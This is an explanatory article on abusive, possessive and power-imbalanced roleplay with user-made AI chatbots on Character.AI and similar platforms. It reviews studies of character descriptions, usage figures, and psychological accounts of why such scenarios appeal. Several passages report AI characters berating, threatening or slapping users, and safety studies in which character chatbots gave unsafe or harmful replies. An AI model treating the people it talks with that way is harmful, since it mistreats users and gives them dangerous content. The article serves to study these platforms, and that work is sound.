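# Abusive and power-imbalanced roleplay with AI characters

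## How character chatbots are made and used

A character chatbot is a program that converses as a character, such as a detective, a video game villain, a pop star or an imaginary husband. Someone writes a description of the character, and a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, produces the character's lines. People use these chatbots largely for roleplay, in which the person and the chatbot take turns improvising a story, each speaking for one side of it. Ordinary users, whom researchers call creators, make the characters on the big platforms. Many popular characters are bosses, bullies, captors or violent lovers who have power over the person chatting with them.

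One chatbot on Character.AI casts the South Korean singer Jungkook as a chief executive and the user as his assistant. In the opening message, the assistant protests that there is too much work to do. He tuts, smirks and replies that "good girls don't talk back". *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of the platform, found that this character had drawn about 25 million interactions, the platform's count of messages exchanged across all users. The scene is tame and will be familiar to readers of office romances, but here the user has to answer him, and his next lines are not written in advance.

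### Making a character

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, lets users build a character by filling in a form that includes five text fields.

| Field | Limit (characters) | What the creator puts there |
|---|---|---|
| Name (required) | 20 | The name that other users see in listings and in the chat |
| Tagline | 50 | A subtitle that helps people find the character |
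| Description | 500 | A few sentences about the character |
| Greeting (required) | 4,096 | The opening message of a new chat |
| Definition | 32,000 | Backstory, and instructions on how to talk and act |

A creator can also add a picture, a voice and up to five tags, hide the definition from other users, and tick a box that has the AI vary the greeting for each new chat. In the form's sample greeting, a neighbour has knocked because his power is out, "but why won't he leave?" A keyword filter blocks some slurs and profanity at this stage, though Kieserman and colleagues found that it works unevenly. They use "description" to mean everything the creator enters, including the greeting, although one field on the form is also called "description".

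Many creators write very little for their characters. According to *character book*, Character.AI's own guide, a quick mode produces an interesting character in less than a minute, and the characters on the home page were all made with tools open to everyone. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) covers about three million characters, collected between July 2024 and January 2025. Only a third had text in the 500-character field, and 4% had a definition. The second figure may be too low, since creators can hide their definitions, but many characters must still consist mostly of their greeting.

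The greeting is the first thing the user sees, and it is also part of the model's input. The CEO's greeting tells the user that they have a job, a boss and a grievance, and it gives the model a manner to continue in. JanitorAI, a rival platform, divides the text differently. Creators there write a biography for human readers only, then a personality, an optional scenario and a first message, which all go to the model. *The Basics*, JanitorAI's guide for creators, says that most models will try to follow the pattern of speech and action in the first message. It advises writing that message in the third person, which makes the model less likely to start writing the user's lines as well.

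The creator also decides who can find the character. Characters on Character.AI are public by default and appear in search. Only people with the link can open an unlisted character, and only the creator can open a private one. The form is designed for one character per chatbot, but many creators write a whole family or classroom into one.

### From the form to the chat

A public character's overview page shows the creator's username, the number of interactions so far and a few AI-generated suggestions for how to begin. When a user opens a chat, the character's greeting appears and the user types a reply. The user and the chatbot can then take the story in any direction.

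Use is very uneven. Half of the 5.76 million characters that Kieserman and colleagues collected in 2025 had 733 interactions or fewer, while the median among the 1,468 most popular was close to 29 million. A few thousand characters therefore account for an outsized share of use, and most of the rest may have had little use beyond their creators and a few visitors.

Before each reply, the platform assembles a prompt, the block of text given to the model. At Character.AI, the prompt draws on the character, the user's persona (who the user is in the story), any pinned memories and the entire conversation so far, according to Groeneveld, in *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计 [译]*, a Chinese translation of the company's post on prompt design. The company builds billions of these prompts a day. The same model can produce both a domineering CEO and a kindly grandmother if the prompts differ. Chai, another chatbot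 app, has about five million user-made characters. Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for developers who submit models to the app, describes a developer's model as the "engine" for these characters' conversations.

Models process language as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can take in only so many at once. According to the documentation of SillyTavern, a program for chatting with characters through a model the user chooses, a character definition of 1,000 tokens cuts the memory of a small model with room for 2,048 roughly in half. Current models have far more room, but JanitorAI still recommends that creators keep permanent text, the part that remains in the prompt throughout, under 2,500 tokens, because longer text risks faster loss of memory within the chat. In a long story, the early scenes may drop out while the character's original set-up remains.

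### How far the text controls the character

Kieserman and colleagues tested whether all of a creator's text reaches the model, and which part the model follows when two parts conflict. They made 90 copies of one character and varied only its stated age. In the first 40 copies, the sentence "I'm 21 years old" appeared in only one of four fields (tagline, description, greeting or definition), with ten copies for each field. The researchers asked each copy its age. Thirty-nine answered correctly and one refused to answer, so text in any of the four fields reaches the model.

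The other 50 copies contained conflicting ages, such as 21 in one field and 61 in another. For some combinations, the age in one field seemed to take priority over the age in the other, though not consistently. Copies with more conflicting ages were more likely to give an age that appeared nowhere in their text. In one test chat, the plain question about age was enough to make the conversation flirtatious.

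This small experiment tested only one fact. A model may keep to a temperament that runs through a long greeting better than to a number that occurs once, and Kieserman and colleagues leave open whether violent descriptions always produce violent characters. But the experiment does show that a description records what its creator wants without determining what the model will say. Users and creators have noticed this too. One Reddit user wanted a character who would fall in love slowly, but she proposed marriage immediately after a single compliment. Some creators warn in the greeting that they do not fully control what follows. A count of violent or controlling descriptions therefore measures what creators asked for, and only the chats themselves could show how often users encountered such behaviour.

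Four parties shape what the CEO character says next. The company runs the platform, chooses the model, sets the filters and assembles the prompt. The model, which may be the company's own or another firm's, generates the words. The creator wrote the premise, perhaps a year ago, and takes no part in the conversation. The user influences each reply because their messages become part of the prompt. If the user plays the CEO's assistant, for example, he will soon behave rather differently if she resigns than if she apologises.

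### Platforms, companions and assistants

*Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), a report from the network-analysis firm Graphika, names five platforms that pioneered an easy way of making characters: Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. People with no technical knowledge can release a character on them within minutes. The report also describes communities on Reddit, 4chan and Discord whose members help one another build characters with open models such as Meta's LLaMA and commercial ones such as Claude and Gemini.

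Good usage figures exist only for Character.AI, and even those should be read with caution. In October 2026 its chief executive, Colin Adams, declared under oath that it had about 12 million monthly active users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, points out that the declaration doesn't make clear whether those numbers date from before or after the company closed open-ended chat to under-18s, which it began doing in late 2025. Two years before the declaration, the New York Times had reported more than 20 million monthly users and an average of over an hour a day, according to Lee and Joseph. If the two sets of figures measure the same thing, the audience seems to have shrunk while average daily use has grown.

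Character.ai has more accounts than active users. State attorneys general put the number of American accounts alone at more than 21 million, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The company is in bankruptcy, but it reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer that intends to keep the platform running had won the auction for it, subject to court approval. Reliable user numbers for the other four platforms are hard to find.

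News coverage and draft laws often group these platforms with "AI companions", and some people do use them that way. Replika, the best-known companion app, gives each user a single chatbot to customise and return to, and markets it as an empathetic friend. Character.AI users instead choose from millions of characters written by strangers and can switch between them at any time. Kieserman and colleagues found that the most popular characters set up a particular situation, much narrower in scope than a lasting partnership. They warn that legislation which treats chatbots mainly as artificial romantic partners could miss how people use the platform. The distinction matters especially for abusive scenarios, because a user who plays the CEO's assistant for an evening has chosen a story with a premise, whereas a Replika user who is treated with contempt is being mistreated by the only companion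 they have on the app.

General assistants such as ChatGPT also differ in that they come with no scene and no part for the user to play. In the chat-log studies that Lee and Joseph review, people use them mainly for tasks like programming and writing. But people also ask general assistants to play characters, sometimes in intimate scenes, and OpenAI lets users make custom chatbots for others to use. Lee and Joseph find Character.AI unusual because it is also a social network. It has profiles, followers and content that users make for one another, yet its users interact almost exclusively by chatting with each other's chatbots.

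### Fan fiction and text roleplay

People wrote stories of this sort together long before language models could be used for this. They have improvised scenes in text on LiveJournal, Reddit, Discord and dedicated roleplaying sites, with each person writing for a character. Fan fiction, amateur writing that extends or alters the plots of existing works, developed over the same period. Archive of Our Own, a fan-run archive, holds an enormous amount of it. Writers there tag their stories in detail so that readers can find particular pairings or plots and avoid others.

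Much of this has moved to chatbot platforms. Lee and Joseph linked roughly one character in four to a particular fandom, meaning the following of an existing book, game, show or celebrity. Kieserman and colleagues found 57% in a random sample of 1,000 characters and 39% among the most popular. Different methods probably explain part of the gap between the studies, since Lee and Joseph used greetings and tuned their search to avoid false matches, while the later study used the whole description, including the name. Both results leave room for many original characters, and the lower fandom share among the most popular characters suggests that originals do rather well. One Reddit user in the later study had a stock of unfinished fan fiction ideas, and now types them into a chat and gets a storyline back.

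Writing with a model does differ from forum roleplay and fan fiction. In a forum roleplay, another person plays the other part, has their own ideas about the plot, and eventually has to stop. Fan fiction has an audience, and its writers form friendships by reviewing and encouraging one another's work. On Character.AI, the creator writes a premise, a stranger and a model turn it into a story, and usually nobody else reads the result. Tags are also less useful. An author on Archive of Our Own knows what is in a story before posting it and can warn readers. The creator of the CEO character can tag only the premise, because the model hasn't yet generated the lines that a user might want a warning about.

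## Power imbalance, possessiveness and violence in character descriptions

Researchers rarely see private chats on Character.AI, but anyone can read the premise of a public character. Kieserman and colleagues read 2,468 character descriptions and recorded what kind of relationship each one set up between the character and the user. They looked for power imbalance, unhealthy attachment, and violence or abuse. A description can have all three or none. The CEO who tells his assistant that good girls don't talk back is an example of power imbalance. He would also count under unhealthy attachment if the description made him jealous or controlling, and under violence or abuse if he yelled at the assistant or was a gangster.

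### Definitions and hard cases

Power imbalance means that the character and the user "have unequal power". The team's codebook, which defined the terms for its coders, gives money, social position and physical strength as the usual sources. A CEO has financial power. A user who plays the character's personal maid has less social power than her employer. The example of physical power is Sukuna, a villain from the manga and anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, who has razed the user's village. A description counts even if nobody misuses the power. It would also count if the user had more power than the character, such as a queen opposite a footman, although the coders often found the character in the stronger position.

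Unhealthy attachment means "controlling or coercive behavior", often in an intimate relationship. Coders could usually recognise it from adjectives: jealous, obsessive, overprotective, overbearing, possessive, controlling or manipulative. Examples in the codebook include a character who "never lets you leave the apartment" and a "yandere", a stock anime figure whose love becomes obsessive and often dangerous. The category therefore covers both a jealous boyfriend and one who keeps the user locked in.

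Violence or abuse is the broadest of the three. It covers violence towards someone, violence on someone's behalf and a generally violent nature, and the violent party can be the character or the user. Yelling, berating and humiliation count, as do slapping and shooting. A blunt insult can be enough, as one example of verbal abuse is a line in which the speaker swears and says "I hate your face". Adjectives such as "ruthless" and "sadistic" also count, as do occupations that imply violence, such as serial killer, even when nobody gets hurt in the text.

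Some set-ups that look alike fall into different categories under these definitions.

| Set-up | Power imbalance | Unhealthy attachment | Violence or abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character is the user's bodyguard | Unclear who has more power | No | No |
| The user and the character come from equally rich families and are to marry | No | No | No |
| An obsessive, clingy lover "will kill for you" | Only if other details show it | Yes | Yes, on the user's behalf |
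| A mafia husband is gentle with the user | Only if other details show it | Only if he is also jealous or controlling | Yes, because of his occupation |
| A partner hits the user | Only if other details show it | Only if the partner is also jealous or controlling | Yes, towards the user |

Kieserman and colleagues mention the bodyguard as a case where it isn't clear who has more power. He is presumably stronger than the user but also works for the user. They treat the rich couple as explicitly equal. In that description, the user is a wealthy man's daughter who is destined to marry another wealthy man. The category compares her power with that of the character, who is just as rich, though a woman whose marriage is already settled arguably doesn't have much power over anything.

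The lover who "will kill for you" comes from a description with 38 million interactions, in which he is also obsessive and much nicer to the user than to others. The gentle mafia husband resembles a character in the codebook who is "violent to everyone but you". In a description with more than 23 million interactions, the user's partner yells at them and slaps them. The description attributes this to his short temper, then adds, "You both love each other....right?"

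Three of these five set-ups count as violence or abuse, but only the partner who hits the user is abusing them. Many users would probably see the other two men as protectors.

### How common the categories are

Kieserman and colleagues collected their 5.76 million descriptions between April and August 2025. They started with a site map that Character.AI published at the time, then went to the page of each creator they found and gathered that person's other public characters. This led them to about 338,000 creators. Their popular sample, which shows the characters that get heavy use, combines the 1,000 English-language characters with the most interactions and the 1,000 with the most upvotes. It contains 1,468 characters because 532 were on both lists. They also drew a random sample of 1,000 English-language characters, which shows what creators typically make.

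Members of the team coded the relationships by hand and used a language model only for simple facts such as a character's gender or age. To check that coders applied the categories consistently, they calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters for rare categories. If two coders each tick a category for 20% of descriptions at random, they will still agree on 68%, mostly because both leave it blank. The team's kappa was 0.82 across all the codes, which by convention is "almost perfect". In the example, this would mean agreeing on about 94% of descriptions. Agreement was higher for unhealthy attachment, which tends to come with telltale adjectives, and coders found power imbalance harder to agree on. Kieserman and colleagues don't give a kappa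 for each category, but their figures for power imbalance are probably the least certain of the three.

| | Popular (1,468) | Random (1,000) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship | 63% | 51% | 1.2 |
| Power imbalance | 26% | 16% | 1.6 |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% | 2.0 |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% | 1.8 |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% | 2.7 |
| School | 20% | 14% | 1.4 |
| High-stakes situation | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |

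"Intimate" covers anything from a spouse to a secret crush, as long as the character or the user wants physical or emotional closeness. Only 5% of the popular descriptions ruled intimacy out, for instance by making the character a sibling. The remaining 32% were ambiguous, and some of these may also be meant for romance, because the coders were cautious about calling a description intimate.

Power imbalance, violence and unhealthy attachment are all more common among popular characters than in the random sample. Unhealthy attachment has the highest ratio of the three, mainly because it is rare in the random sample. The gaps in percentage points are nearly the same, at ten for power imbalance, ten for violence and nine for attachment. The ratio for organised crime is the largest but also the least precise. Three per cent of the random sample is only about 30 characters, and rounding alone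 would allow a ratio anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4.

Popular characters are also more often romantic, and jealous and domineering characters may tend to appear in romances, but a rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the gaps. If every description with one of the three qualities were also intimate, power imbalance would occur in 41% of the popular intimate descriptions and 31% of the random intimate ones. The figures would be 29% and 18% for unhealthy attachment, and 35% and 24% for violence. This assumption is certainly too strong, since a violent character can simply be an enemy. The remaining gaps may not reflect what users want, because interactions also depend on which characters the platform shows them.

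In one organised-crime scenario, with 27 million interactions, the user owes a large debt and has fallen into the mafia's hands. "Mafia Boss Fling" has almost 134 million interactions. Another character is a yakuza boss whose spouse, played by the user, is in constant danger because of his work. School stories are more common and often much milder, with classrooms, homework and group projects, though one pairs the user with a class bully who says the user looks weak. Some characters in these stories are written as minors.

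High-stakes situations involve danger, coercion or a loss of control. They include kidnappings, gunshot wounds and drunkenness, but also the romance trope of two people sharing a room with only one bed. Two of the harsher examples are popular characters from the military shooter *Call of Duty*. Both begin with the user as a prisoner of a task force, and in one the task force has decided to torture the user until they confess. Unlike the other settings, high-stakes situations are no more common among popular characters than among random ones.

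### What the percentages can and cannot tell us

The three percentages cannot be added together, because one description can fall into several categories. For example, the codebook uses Sukuna's destruction of the village to illustrate physical power, but it is plainly violent too. Between 26% and 66% of popular characters' descriptions have at least one of the three qualities. The share is 26% if every jealous or violent description also contains a power imbalance, and 66% if no description has more than one quality. For random characters, the share is between 16% and 37%. So at least a third of popular descriptions, and at least 63% of random ones, have none of the three qualities.

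The 22% for violence includes gentle gangsters, soldiers, murderous villains and lovers who would kill for the user, as well as characters who are violent towards the user. It is especially easy to misread as the share of popular characters who abuse the user, which Kieserman and colleagues don't report. They say that violence by characters towards users was more common than the reverse, but give no number. NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, the engineering school's summary of the research, comes closer by describing the 22% as "references to violence, including aggressive behavior or dangerous situations", but the coders recorded dangerous situations separately, under high stakes.

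The gap in violence between popular and random characters depends partly on how violence is defined. Kieserman and colleagues treat membership of the mafia or another criminal organisation as a sign of violence. If they counted every such character as violent, then 14% of the popular descriptions and 9% of the random ones were violent for some other reason, and leaving out the gangsters would shrink the gap from ten percentage points to five. Many of those gangsters could be pleasant to the user.

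The percentages also count all violence equally, whether it is a single adjective or a whole greeting about a beating. Kieserman and colleagues note that the language in violent descriptions was "not overly graphic", and in some of them the violence is an obstacle for the user to overcome. One character is abusive and hates the user, who then finds a way to make him fall in love. A tally of violent descriptions counts him the same as the partner who slaps the user, although their plots develop differently.

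Finally, each percentage is a share of characters, so a character with 800 million interactions counts the same as one with 20 million. The violent characters could therefore account for more or less than 22% of the interactions in the popular sample. Each interaction is one message, so a character with a few devoted users can have more interactions than one that many people tried once.

### Toxic partners and arranged marriages

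Lee and Joseph used software to look for recurring plots in 2.1 million English-language greetings, rather than reading a few thousand descriptions closely. To collect the greetings, they started with creators featured on Character.AI's home page, found more through the lists of accounts each person followed, and took up to five characters per creator. They left out greetings of 50 letters or fewer, which mostly just said hello.

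Lee and Joseph used a topic model, which groups similar texts without a list of plots to look for. They first replaced the names of people and works with a blank so that the software wouldn't put all the Harry Potter characters together. The software then turned each greeting into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped greetings with similar numbers. Each group needed at least 250 greetings. Lee and Joseph read the results and labeled each group, with some suggestions from a language model. They excluded greetings of more than 500 letters from this part of the work because long greetings tended to dominate the groups and often contained several plots.

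To test the groups, Lee and Joseph showed annotators 200 greetings, each with four possible plots and the option "None of the above". The annotators agreed with the model on 69% of them, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When they disagreed, they usually thought that none of the plots applied, and much less often preferred a different one. The model seems to find plots that exist but to assign too many greetings to them. Lee and Joseph therefore advise using its figures to compare plots, not to estimate how common each one is.

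Relationship drama with male characters was among the most popular plots. The boyfriends and husbands range from supportive and sensitive to jealous and abusive, and the worst of them cheat, argue and behave aggressively towards the user. In one common version, the partner is cold or distant and the user has to win his love. In a milder version, the boyfriend would rather play video games than pay attention to the user. Several other groups of greetings involve arranged marriages, often to a mafia boss or a prince, in which one spouse is happy with the match and the other is not.

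These plots give the user a problem to work on, which may be part of why they suit a chatbot. A greeting has to give the user something to reply to, and a husband who resents the marriage does this in a sentence or two. Many of the most-used characters do the same. Of the ten with the most interactions in Lee and Joseph's data, four greet the user with an insult or a threat. Sukuna, with 333 million interactions, says "Bow down before me, you fool." Alice the Bully, with 259 million, bumps into the user on purpose and calls them a dweeb. The top ten also includes a billionaire CEO whom the user meets on a city street and a psychologist who politely asks what brings them here today.

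Many plots are not hostile, however. The most popular romantic plot was about shy crushes at school, where the obstacle is awkwardness and nobody is cruel. Other groups of greetings let users play through coming out as transgender, or have a partner comfort them when they are overwhelmed. Lee and Joseph think most of the platform is relatively benign fan fiction.

### Who has the power, and who is the woman

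Kieserman and colleagues' figure for power imbalance combines stories in which the character is stronger with those in which the user is. Lee and Joseph measured the direction of the imbalance by asking two graduate students, who didn't know the purpose of the task, to read 300 randomly chosen greetings each. The students judged whether each greeting portrayed the user as more powerful than the other characters, less powerful, or about the same or unclear. They then judged the user's femininity in the same way.

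| Compared with the other characters, the user is | More | Less | Same or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | 16.8% | 42.8% | 40.4% |
| Feminine | 33.3% | 9.7% | 57.0% |

The user was less powerful about two and a half times as often as they were more powerful. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 600 judgements the 95% confidence intervals for "less powerful" (38.6% to 47.2%) and "more powerful" (12.6% to 21.2%) don't overlap. The intervals for femininity don't overlap either.

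The students saw unequal power far more often than Kieserman and colleagues did. In almost 60% of the students' judgements, either the user or the character had more power, whereas only 16% of the random descriptions in the later study had a power imbalance. The samples differ somewhat, but the difference in what the two studies asked probably matters more. The students had to compare the user with the character every time, and a nervous new student facing a confident classmate could easily count as less powerful. Kieserman and colleagues were looking for set-ups built on inequality, like a boss and an assistant. Any estimate of how common unequal power is on Character.AI therefore depends on how much inequality is required to count.

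Lee and Joseph also compared the words used for the user in greetings with those used for other characters. They extracted phrases that follow forms of "to be", such as "a doctor" in "you were a doctor". Users were typically "alone", "a new student" or a "friend", while other characters were bullies, "rude" or "cold". They then used an established method that places words on two scales, from weak to strong and from man to woman, based on how people use them in ordinary language. The 100 phrases most typical of users were weaker and more feminine on these scales than the 100 most typical of other characters. The result was the same with lists of 500 phrases.

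The gender results need more caution than the power results. Greetings rarely state the user's gender, and the main exception among the most typical phrases is "pregnant". More than half of the students' judgements about femininity were "same or unclear". Where a greeting gave no direct clue, a student might have thought the user more feminine because the user was timid or dependent. Word scales have a similar weakness because they reflect stereotypes in the language they come from. The measures of power and gender may therefore partly measure the same thing. Still, the gender results fit what is known about the characters. Of the popular descriptions in Kieserman and colleagues' sample that indicate a gender, 87% include a man and only 17% include a woman.

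Lee and Joseph worry that greetings like these subtly reinforce gender roles, though they add that such plots closely resemble existing romance fiction. Domineering characters can also be women. Laufer's *AI love you* (2025), a master's thesis at Charles University in Prague, examined the top search results for partners on Character.AI in October 2024. The leading boyfriends were mafia bosses with about 120 million interactions each, and the leading husbands included cold CEOs and men in forced marriages. The top girlfriends and wives were also rude, jealous, unfaithful or abusive, and gentle partners of either gender were in the minority. The main difference was in popularity. The most popular girlfriend, a rude ex, had 51 million interactions, less than half as many as each of the mafia bosses. Laufer examined a small selection of characters by hand, so the thesis shows that domineering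 women are popular but not how common they are on the platform.

### The gap between descriptions and conversations

Both large studies cover only public, English-language characters on a single platform. The language restriction is the smaller problem, at least for Character.AI, since 83% of the characters Lee and Joseph collected had English greetings. The restriction to public characters may matter more, because creators who want an especially harsh or embarrassing scenario have good reason to keep the character private. Neither team collected every public character. Kieserman and colleagues cite a total of 18 million characters on the platform, about three times as many as they gathered, and noticed that the site map lacked some popular celebrities and franchises.

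The data are also getting old. Lee and Joseph's paper appeared in conference proceedings in May 2026, but they finished collecting greetings in January 2025, and Kieserman and colleagues finished their data collection that August. Both teams finished before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s. If teenagers accounted for much of the interest in school stories, for example, the list of popular characters could look quite different now.

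It is unclear how far the figures apply to JanitorAI, SpicyChat and other rivals, some of which allow sexual content that Character.AI tries to block. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) compared 16 platforms in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, but they studied how characters reply, not how common each type of character is. On each platform, they put a standard set of 5,000 questions to 100 popular characters, 50 per character, and the same set to 100 other characters. The questions were designed to draw out unsafe answers on subjects such as fraud, crime, prejudice and manipulation. On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65% of the questions, compared with 18% for ordinary language models.

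A character's personality and role made some difference. Cruel characters gave unsafe answers about 13 percentage points more often than the average for their platform, and villains and members of criminal groups did so more than 15 points more often. The user's enemies were 8 points above average, while friends were 4 points below it. This is evidence that a dark description affects what the model says. But the differences are modest compared with the overall rate, and even a friendly character on a typical platform would give an unsafe answer more often than not. Wei and colleagues also started a new chat for each question, and an unsafe answer to a question about fraud is different from cruelty towards the user. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the mafia husband stays gentle, or whether the partner who slaps the user in the greeting does it again.

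Characters with mild descriptions can still give harmful replies, which a count of violent or possessive descriptions would miss. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used simulated users to talk to characters on Character.AI. The researchers chose two characters they considered neutral, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend", and deliberately avoided ones such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Handsome and Toxic Boyfriend", which could have inflated the amount of harm they found. Most of the replies were neutral or caring in tone, but the researchers classed 35.7% of replies as harmful. The simulated users followed scenarios designed to test the characters, so real conversations may well be less harmful.

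## Why people write and play these scenarios, and what demand this shows

Mafia bosses and jealous husbands draw tens of millions of interactions on Character.AI, and it is tempting to conclude that a lot of people want to be mistreated. That argument has three premises:

1. Domineering, possessive and violent characters are more common among the most-used characters than among characters in general.
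2. People use the characters they prefer.
3. What they prefer about these characters is the abuse.

The first premise is true of Character.AI and the second is roughly true, but there is little evidence for the third.

### From message counts to preferences

Power imbalance, unhealthy attachment and violence are all over-represented in Kieserman and colleagues' popular sample, but these themes do not make a character likely to become popular. If the random sample's 9% rate for unhealthy attachment holds across all 5.76 million characters they collected, about 520,000 characters are jealous or controlling, and about 260 of those made the popular list. That is one in 2,000, about twice the rate for the other characters, which is one in 4,400.

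Lee and Joseph found that 1.6% of characters on the platform, about 48,000, accounted for more than 80% of all interactions. The average character in this group had roughly 250 times as many interactions as the average character outside it, a gap that probably reflects more than how much users liked them. Popular characters are easier to come across, which brings them more users, so a small early lead can grow into a huge one. Some creators also already have an audience. The ten with the most followers had between 135,000 and 350,000 each, which gives a bully character released by one of them a much better start than a newcomer's. Neither research team could see which characters Character.AI shows to whom, so we don't know how much of the concentration comes from ranking.

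Heavy users may also inflate the counts, but the two studies disagree about what the counter records. Kieserman and colleagues say it records messages, while Lee and Joseph say it records separate chats. If it counts messages, the partner character who slaps the user could have reached 23 million interactions with 2.3 million people who sent ten messages each, or with 23,000 people who sent a thousand each. Some users could certainly send a thousand, since several posted screen-time app records on Reddit showing 19 hours or more a day on Character.AI.

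Upvotes are a useful check because they count how many people liked a character, regardless of how much each person wrote. Kieserman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between upvotes and interactions, where 1 would be a perfect match, so heavily used characters tend to be liked by many people, though there are plenty of exceptions. The partner who slaps the user has about 350 upvotes per million interactions, about the same as "Mafia Boss Fling". The class bully who says the user looks weak has about 70. His users may not like him much, or a few of them may write to him a great deal.

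Some of the rudest popular characters owe part of their success to existing fiction. Six of the ten most-used characters in Lee and Joseph's data come from games, anime or manga, including three of the four that greet the user with an insult or a threat. People who open a chat with Sukuna presumably want him to be as rude as he is in the original. But the fame of existing characters can't explain the wider pattern, because characters from existing fandoms make up a smaller share of the popular sample than of the random one.

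Filters, by contrast, probably make the popular list understate demand for sexual scenarios, and perhaps for the more violent ones too. Creators have less reason to write a scene that Character.AI will cut short, and people who want one can go to a rival platform. The list also can't show demand for characters that nobody has made well. One Reddit user who loves the Victorian era, for example, had yet to find a great chatbot for it.

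Most characters in the random sample have had few visitors, so ranking can't have promoted them much, yet somebody chose to write each one, including the bosses and the gangsters. This suggests that interest in these scenarios doesn't come only from the rankings. It isn't proof of a strong desire, since creators may copy what is already popular and a character takes little effort to make.

### Roleplay on other platforms

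Character.AI's rankings and filters don't affect people who choose their own model. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from apps and individuals to hundreds of models. Roleplay accounted for about 52% of the tokens handled by open models, which anyone can download. These models had about a third of all traffic by late 2025. Across all models, open and closed, roleplay came close to programming in total volume.

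Within roleplay, nearly 60% of tokens fell under roleplaying games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. These figures suggest that most roleplay isn't primarily sexual, although the method could easily miss some sexual roleplay. OpenRouter's software classifies a small sample of requests, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. In a roleplay, that text will often be the instructions or the character description, so a story that becomes sexual later may still count as a game. The software also has no category for cruelty or domination, so a roleplay with a mafia husband could fall under games, writing or adult content, depending on how his description begins.

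The 52% is also a share of text, not people. An app that sends the story so far with every message uses a lot of tokens on a long roleplay, so a fairly small group of enthusiasts could account for much of the total. OpenRouter's customers include many developers and are not typical of the public. OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose employees wrote the paper, both have a commercial interest in AI use. Still, even a much smaller figure would mean that many people seek out roleplay without a home page suggesting characters to them.

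Some of what they seek out is dark. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examines fan fiction and erotica in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and interprets them as personalised fantasy. In one example, two heroes from an existing story return with wicked smiles and a "dark aura". *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent* (2026) examines adult chatbots on FlowGPT, a site where users share chatbots and prompts, and 307 conversations that users made public. It lists expressing violent thoughts as part of the experience, along with virtual intimacy, sexual delusion and obtaining unsafe content. People who publish their chats may differ a good deal from those who keep them private, so the study is better evidence that such use exists than of how common it is.

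### Cruelty as an obstacle

The third premise, that people want the abuse itself, is hard to assess because no one has compared characters who differ only in whether they are abusive. The mafia husband, for example, is also rich, devoted and dangerous to the user's enemies, and any of these traits could be the attraction.

Romance fiction offers one explanation. Its heroes are often cold or hostile at first, and most of the plot is about the heroine getting past this. Dark romance goes further. *Dark-Romance-Bücher zwischen Leselust und Moralpanik* (Döring, 2025) describes heroines who pass over the ideal son-in-law for criminals, psychopaths, mafia bosses and gang members. Many popular AI characters closely resemble these men. When the user has to make an abusive character fall in love, his cruelty makes his eventual affection mean more, and the user can enjoy the plot without enjoying the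 cruelty for its own sake.

The audience for such fiction is large and mostly female. Romance novels earned almost $1.5 billion in 2022, and 82% of their readers were women, according to *My bloody valentine* (Hackett and Coghlan, 2025). In interviews described in the University of Liverpool's *Romantasy* (2026), women who read romantic fantasy novels said the books let them experience romantic and sexual fantasies that they might not in the real world.

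But the resemblance to romance explains where the plots come from better than why a particular person picks one. Hackett and Coghlan note that little research exists on how many readers crime romance attracts, and Character.AI's users may not be the same people. Romance readers also expect things to work out, but the greeting in which the partner slaps the user gives no such assurance, and he will reform only if the user and the model write that into the story. Some popular scenes, such as the interrogation by soldiers, need not involve romance at all.

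A simpler explanation is that conflict makes a better story. One Reddit user in Kieserman and colleagues' study complained that a favourite character, once adventurous, never took the initiative any more. Another enjoyed not knowing exactly what the chatbot would say. A hostile character can take the initiative and surprise the user. In *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI. Several said they preferred literature with dark themes and wanted the same from roleplay. One argued that the books he or she valued needed despair as well as hope.

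However, high-stakes situations such as kidnappings are no more common among popular characters than among random ones, which suggests that danger and conflict aren't enough to make a character popular. The popular stories about shy school crushes also have no hostility. Conflict helps explain why users want a character who resists them in some way, but not why they want him to be controlling or violent.

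### Being overpowered while staying in control

Fantasies of submission and force are common, and psychologists have studied them for decades. Joyal, Cossette and Lapierre (2015), in *What exactly is an unusual sexual fantasy?*, found that submission and domination were common themes among women and men. Their survey covered more than 1,500 adults in Quebec, and between 30% and 60% of the women reported submissive fantasies, such as being tied up, according to CTV News. People who had one kind of fantasy also tended to have the other. Those who reported even one submissive fantasy also tended to have a higher overall score across all kinds of sexual fantasy, which suggests that submission is part of a generally active imagination.

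Fantasies of forced sex are a narrower and more troubling category. *Women's erotic rape fantasies* (Bivona, 2008) surveyed 355 female undergraduates and found that 62% had had such a fantasy. Among these women, the median frequency was about four times a year, though 14% had them at least weekly. The fantasies were wholly erotic in 45% of cases, wholly unpleasant in 9%, and a mixture in 46%, so a person may enjoy part of a fantasy while disliking the rest.

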